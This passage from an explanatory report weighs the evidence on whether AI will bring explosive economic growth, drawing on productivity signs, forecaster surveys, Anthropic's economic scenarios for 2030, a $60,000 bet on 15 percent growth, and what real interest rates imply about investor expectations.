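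Christiano has become less confident in a slow takeoff. He first gave a 30 percent chance that output would double in one year without first having doubled over four years, and later raised it to 40–50 percent, mostly in cases close to the boundary between slow and fast. He thinks a slow takeoff is very likely if AI revenue reaches tens of trillions of dollars before AI transforms the economy. If revenue reaches only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome depends more on how much investors spend in anticipation. Anthropic and OpenAI's combined annualized revenue is already about $131 billion, which is within the lower range.

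History gives some reason to expect a warning. AI Impacts looked for times when world output doubled without first doubling over a period four times as long. It found only one clear case, between 4000 and 3000 BCE, and most likely a second between 10,000 and 4000 BCE. The industrial revolution was not one of them. But estimates of ancient output are very rough, and none of the earlier accelerations came from a technology that companies could copy as quickly as software.

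### Signs to watch

The table lists five signs that would help distinguish the views. The view that the savings are small and the view that the gains will be slow share a column because they differ mainly in how large the eventual gain will be. People who think GDP misses much of what AI produces would expect lower measured productivity and output growth even if AI were changing a great deal.

| Sign | If gains stay small or arrive slowly | If explosive growth is approaching | Latest reading | Likeliest false alarm |
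|---|---|---|---|---|
| Productivity outside the AI sector | Grows near its usual rate, or a point or two faster | Speeds up in most industries for several years | Nonfarm business up 2.4% in a year; manufacturing down 0.1% | Recovery from a recession |
| Labour's share of income | Stays steady or drifts down | Falls quickly and keeps falling | 52.7%, a record low; no fall up to early 2026 after correcting for tariffs | Tariffs, or profits rising faster than pay in a boom |
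| Work completed without human help | Limited to separate tasks | Covers whole jobs in many occupations | AI used in 5.7% of work hours in mid-2025, mostly for separate tasks | Work that people later have to check or redo |
| AI prices compared with wages | Keep falling towards the cost of computing | Stop falling while AI output keeps growing fast | Nebius's chip rents up 17–21%; Anthropic's prices down | A shortage of chips or electricity |
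| Growth that keeps rising as output rises | Levels off after a temporary increase | Each doubling of output takes less time than the last | US GDP growth of 4.3% at an annual rate in one quarter | An investment boom or a rebound |

Productivity gains inside the technology industry are weaker evidence than gains elsewhere. In Fortune (2026), Stephen Brown of Capital Economics noted that output in information and communication industries rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell, and concluded that AI was contributing a lot to productivity growth. But these industries were also selling the equipment and services for the AI boom, and some of their earlier job cuts reversed pandemic hiring. Similar gains in hospitals, shops and construction would be harder to explain without AI, especially if the firms that used it most improved first.

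The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* reports that people used AI in 4.1 percent of work hours in late 2024. That share could approach 100 percent without AI finishing any job on its own. Nordhaus uses the example of an aircraft to explain the difference between assisting workers and replacing them. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles the output per pilot, but a drone needs no pilot, so the supply of pilots no longer limits the number of flights. A useful statistic would therefore count work that customers accept and pay for without anyone at the supplier having checked it. Anthropic's ratings of how far Claude has automated the company's research come closest, but they cover only one company. Faster progress in an AI laboratory would be an earlier but less direct sign.

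A single quarter of GDP growth would be strong evidence of a transition only if it were extraordinarily high. FAI's *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026) fits a simple statistical model to US growth since late 2020 and calculates the range in which 99 percent of quarters should fall. Growth of 5 percent is within this range, so the recent 4.3 percent is consistent with the old trend, but 10 percent would be well outside it. The range is wide, probably because the data include the recovery from the pandemic, so a slow acceleration could continue for several years without any quarter falling outside it.

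FAI also describes an earlier growth forecast that proved wrong. In 2001 the inventor Ray Kurzweil argued that information technology would allow the US economy to grow by more than 3.5 percent a year. Between 2002 and 2024 it did so only in 2004, at the start of the housing bubble, and in 2021, when it rebounded from the pandemic recession. Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, which compares output with its previous peak, would rule out a rebound.

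An investment boom is harder to rule out as the cause of faster growth while spending on data centres is still rising. If that spending levelled off and growth then fell back, a boom would be the likely explanation for the earlier rise. If growth instead kept rising for several years after spending levelled off, in industries that don't supply the boom, that would be much stronger evidence that a larger economy was speeding up its own growth.

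## What forecasters, bettors and financial markets expect

The growth figures so far fit several of these views. Most forecasters expect US growth of about 2.5 percent a year until 2030, and only a little more if AI advances very quickly. A few people have bet that output per person will grow by 15 percent within a single year by the end of 2033. Interest rates give no clear sign that investors expect similar growth.

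### What five groups predicted

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Participants predicted US GDP growth, TFP growth, employment and inequality, among other things, for 2030 and 2050. They also gave separate predictions for scenarios of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030.

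In the rapid case, AI is better than people at most mental and physical tasks, and just as cheap and reliable. It shortens years of research to months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory. Economists gave this case a 14 percent chance on average, superforecasters 12.6 percent and the public 18.1 percent.

The table shows each group's median forecast of average yearly GDP growth. "AI experts" combines the company employees and the policy researchers.

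| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029, rapid AI progress | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists were slightly more optimistic than most official and private forecasters. Of nine other forecasts for 2025–2029 that Karger and colleagues collected, eight were between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. The economists' most common reason for not giving higher forecasts was that new technologies take a long time to spread. They also mentioned an ageing population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

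We can learn little about the effect of very capable AI from the forecasts for 2025–2029, because in the rapid case it might arrive only at the end of 2030. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are more informative, because firms would have had 15 years to use it by then. Even so, the median economist expected growth below the 4.1 percent average of 1951–1973. Forecasters didn't have to forecast the years in between, however, so neither set of forecasts would include a boom in the 2030s. If growth jumped to 10 percent for five years in that decade and then fell back to 3 percent, the economy would end up about 39 percent larger than with steady 3 percent growth.

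Participants were also very unsure. The median economist gave a 10 percent chance that growth would be 7 percent or more in 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid. The equivalent figure for AI experts was 9.3 percent, and some forecast growth well above 10 percent.

The survey responses may lean towards caution. The survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which could have pulled answers towards those rates, and it probably included few people who expect the fastest progress.

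### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about economics

Tom Cunningham, an economist whose collection of forecasts appears below, argues that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Karger and colleagues conclude the opposite.

Suppose two economists agree that rapid AI progress would add one percentage point to growth, but one gives it a 10 percent chance and the other 20 percent. Their overall growth forecasts then differ by only 0.1 points. If both give it a 14 percent chance, but one expects it to add one point and the other four, their forecasts differ by 0.42 points.

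Karger and colleagues applied this idea to the economists' growth forecasts for 2030. They divided the total variance, a measure of how spread out the possible outcomes are, into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth at a given pace | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about the pace | 4.9% |
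| Disagreement among economists about the pace | 0.3% |

About 98 percent of the disagreement is therefore about AI's economic effects. Some of this could still be disagreement about AI itself, because two people who both accept the "rapid" case may imagine quite different AI systems.

The result also depends on economists expecting rapid progress to have only a small effect on growth. If someone thinks rapid progress would raise growth from 2 to 20 percent, increasing the probability of rapid progress from 10 to 20 percent adds 1.8 percentage points to their growth forecast. The calculation is therefore good evidence about why economists disagree with one another, but weaker evidence about why they disagree with people who expect explosive growth.

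Later surveys found similar expectations. In February 2026, members of a separate expert panel thought rapid progress more likely, but their economic forecasts were much the same. The panel returned to the timing of rapid progress in its eighth round, in April and May, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. By October, about 80 percent of each group in one of the institute's surveys thought the world would have changed little by the end of 2030, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026).

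Forecasters have a poor record of predicting AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* found that both groups underestimated progress on three benchmarks. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) compared 18 months of predictions with outcomes and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. Leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

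This is a good reason to raise the probability of rapid progress, but it matters less for these growth forecasts. Even if economists were certain of rapid progress, their median forecast for 2025–2029 would still be only 3.3 percent.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) calculates what the US economy would look like in 2030 under three sets of assumptions. It doesn't predict growth or attach probabilities. The dollar figures below come from Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, which accompanies the paper.

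| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work tasks AI can help with or do | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use it for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Work tasks done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI's tasks that it does alone | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| GDP in 2030, at 2025 prices | $34.1 trillion | $36.3 trillion | $44.4 trillion |
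| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth over the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

In the extreme scenario, the only one with double-digit growth, more than half of the extra GDP comes from additional capital. The capital stock is 56 percent larger than it would be without AI, and GDP is 32 percent higher. If capital were harder to expand, with a third of the responsiveness that Korinek and colleagues assume, GDP would be 21 percent higher.

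The scenario also requires extremely fast adoption. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026, AI could affect 14 percent of work tasks and people used it in a tenth of those cases, or about 1.4 percent of all work. To reach 30 percent by the start of 2030, that share would have to multiply by about 2.4 every year. The three scenarios barely differ until 2027, so today's GDP figures can't rule any of them out.

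The 15.4 percent growth in this model comes from moving a lot of office work to AI in a few years. It is not hyperbolic, and it would probably fall once most of that work had moved. AI also speeds up research, but physical tasks hold research back so much that the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger by 2030. The model leaves out robots and some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up. More than one reviewer thought it underestimated AI's effect on technological progress, while others saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment.

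The team also surveyed 10,980 American adults about what AI will be able to do, how much people will use it and how much time it will save. When they put each person's answers into the model, the median result was GDP 8.6 percent higher by 2030. This implies about 3.7 percent growth a year, well above the 2.4 percent that the public predicted directly in Karger and colleagues' survey. People may not have worked out what their beliefs about AI imply for growth, or they may expect obstacles that the model omits.

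### The range of published forecasts

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 studies by how much they expect AI to add to yearly growth.

| Forecast | Percentage points added per year |
|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 0.07 |
| Arnon | 0.15 |
| IMF, for Europe | 0.2 |
| European Central Bank | 0.29 |
| OECD (2024), for the United States | 0.25–0.6 |
| Aghion and Bunel | 0.68–1.3 |
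| Goldman Sachs | 1.5 |
| Bank for International Settlements | 2.5 |
| Baily, Brynjolfsson and Korinek | 2.8 |
| Korinek and Suh | 18 |
| GATE | 30 |

The highest figure is more than 400 times the lowest, but some studies forecast TFP and others GDP, and the last two figures are total growth rates rather than additions to growth. Korinek and Suh's 18 percent assumes that AI can do all work within 20 years. Ege Erdil, who helped develop GATE, doesn't expect 30 percent growth in the United States over the next ten years.

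Ten of the 14 studies expect AI to add 1.5 points or less, but this is weaker evidence than it looks because many share inputs. An error in one of those inputs would affect several forecasts. The IMF study reuses Acemoglu's figures for cost savings and for how much automation pays off. The European Central Bank study uses his method, and Arnon relies on the same computer vision study as Acemoglu. The Bank for International Settlements based its assumption partly on Goldman Sachs's forecast.

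Forecasters treat AI mainly as a source of spending in their forecasts for next year. According to 凤凰网, citing Bloomberg, large banks expect US growth to fall from 2.6 percent this year to 1.9–2.5 percent in 2027 because they think the fastest growth in AI investment is over. Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) reports that macroeconomists see little risk of a recession soon and consider a collapse in AI spending the most likely cause of the next one.

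### A bet on 15 percent growth

In August 2026 three people bet a total of $60,000 on very fast growth. William MacAskill, the philosopher who co-wrote *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, staked $10,000 against $40,000 from the economist Ben Moll. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 against $100,000 from Andrew Ho.

They win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real US GDP per person is at least 15 percent above its previous peak. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* defines the previous peak as the highest level in any quarter at least one year earlier. Like Erdil and Besiroglu's definition of explosive growth, this rules out a rebound from a recession. If GDP per person fell from 100 to 85 and recovered to 98 a year later, it would have grown by 15.3 percent, but they would win only if it reached 115.

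The bettors also agreed to count only humans in the population, even if official statistics someday include AI systems. The bet ends as soon as an official release shows a qualifying quarter, and later revisions don't reopen it. If the figure falls between 14.5 and 15.5 percent, the bettors wait for the government's third estimate. The fast-growth side would win under Anthropic's extreme scenario. The scenario's 15.4 percent is a logarithmic rate, which corresponds to ordinary growth of 16.6 percent, or about 16 percent per person.

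The fast-growth side gains $4 for every $1 it risks. If p is the probability of fast growth, the bet breaks even when

4p = 1 − p

so p is 20 percent. This doesn't mean that anyone thinks the chance is exactly 20 percent. If money were equally useful in both cases, MacAskill would want to bet at any probability above 20 percent and Moll at any probability below it.

But money might be worth less to the winners if the economy had boomed. If a dollar is then worth only v times as much as it would be otherwise, the break-even probability is

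p = 1 / (1 + 4v)

| Value of a dollar after fast growth | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| The same | 20% |
| Half | 33% |
| A quarter | 50% |

Someone who expected to be twice as rich after a boom, and therefore to value an extra dollar half as much, would need to think fast growth had at least a 33 percent chance for the bet to be worthwhile. Moll would also find it easier to pay $40,000 after a boom, so he could think the chance was 30 percent and still like the bet. The stakes rise with consumer prices, which preserves what the money can buy but doesn't make up for the winner needing it less.

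MacAskill's case is different because his winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or similar problems, which might need money more urgently in a boom. Neither side has set money aside, so each relies on the other's reputation. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* sides with Moll but considers the disagreement sincere.

An earlier bet avoided some of these problems because one side paid up front, while the money was still worth something to the other. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 2030. In effect, Yudkowsky borrowed at about 5.5 percent a year above inflation. If many people expected AI to end the world or make everyone rich, many would want similar loans, and interest rates should rise.

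### What interest rates show

The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish developed this argument for bond markets. People generally prefer steady spending to being poor now and rich later. If they expect to be much richer in ten years, they have less reason to save and more reason to borrow, which pushes up real interest rates (rates minus inflation). Expecting a catastrophe would also push up real rates, because people would see little point in saving for a future they might not live to see.

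The standard formula is

real interest rate = impatience + γ × expected growth in spending per person

Impatience is how much people prefer spending now to spending later when their income stays the same. The number γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. If γ is 1, someone who spends twice as much values an extra dollar half as much. If impatience is 1 percent and γ is 1, the real interest rate is 2.5 percent when people expect growth of 1.5 percent, and 16 percent when they expect growth of 15 percent.

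The rate on a ten-year bond reflects the whole decade, and investors may think that fast growth is possible but not certain. In the next table, ordinary growth means 1.5 percent a year for ten years, and fast growth means five years at 1.5 percent followed by five at 15 percent.

| Chance of fast growth | Ten-year real rate if γ is 1 | Ten-year real rate if γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
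| 20% | 3.5% | 5.7% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 8.7% |
| 100% | 9.1% | 17.9% |

Bond yields would be clearly higher if investors were confident of fast growth, but a 20 percent chance, the figure implied by the bet's odds, adds only about one percentage point when γ is 1. If the boom happens, people will be nearly twice as rich as they would otherwise be, so the bond's payment will be worth about half as much to them. A 20 percent chance of that loss lowers the bond's price by about 9 percent, or roughly 1 percent for each year until it pays out.

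Real rates today are far below the high figures. 凤凰网 reports that US mortgage rates are approaching 7 percent, and that the banks expect core inflation of 2.4–2.7 percent at the end of 2027. Mortgage rates are usually about two points above the yield on ten-year government bonds, so the ten-year real rate is probably around 2.5 percent. That is strong evidence that investors as a group don't confidently expect 15 percent growth within the decade. It is much weaker evidence against their seeing a 10 or 20 percent chance of such growth, because nobody knows impatience or γ precisely enough to say what the rate would be without that chance.

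A change in real rates could be more informative than their level, but most of their large rise since 2021 came too early to reflect expectations about language models. The yield on ten-year inflation-protected government bonds rose from about minus 1 percent at the end of 2021 to about 1.5 percent when ChatGPT launched in November 2022, mainly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. The Federal Reserve is still a likely cause of high rates, since most economists in the banks' outlook expect two or three more increases within four months.

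AI investment can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting explosive growth. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with home buyers and other firms for the same savings. According to Econbrowser, the largest cloud companies plan to raise their capital spending to $500 billion above the 2026 level. These companies evidently expect good returns, but a data centre can be profitable without the whole economy growing by 15 percent a year. Government borrowing can also raise rates, because investors who buy additional government bonds have less to lend to everyone else.

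Other forces could keep rates low even if investors expected a boom. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, office workers earn 31 percent less in total than they would without AI, and nearly all of the extra income goes to owners of capital. Workers who feared this would save more, which would push rates down. In the model, the return on capital rises only from 6.5 to 8.3 percent, but the model doesn't yet link that return to growth as the formula above does. Korinek and colleagues say adding this link could raise the return substantially.

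Comparing bonds of different maturities could help separate these explanations. The Federal Reserve's decisions mostly affect rates over the next few years. If investors came to expect a boom in the 2030s, the rates implied for those years should rise much more than rates for 2027. Heavy government borrowing could also raise long-term rates, so the evidence of an expected boom would be stronger if rates also rose in countries with little new debt.
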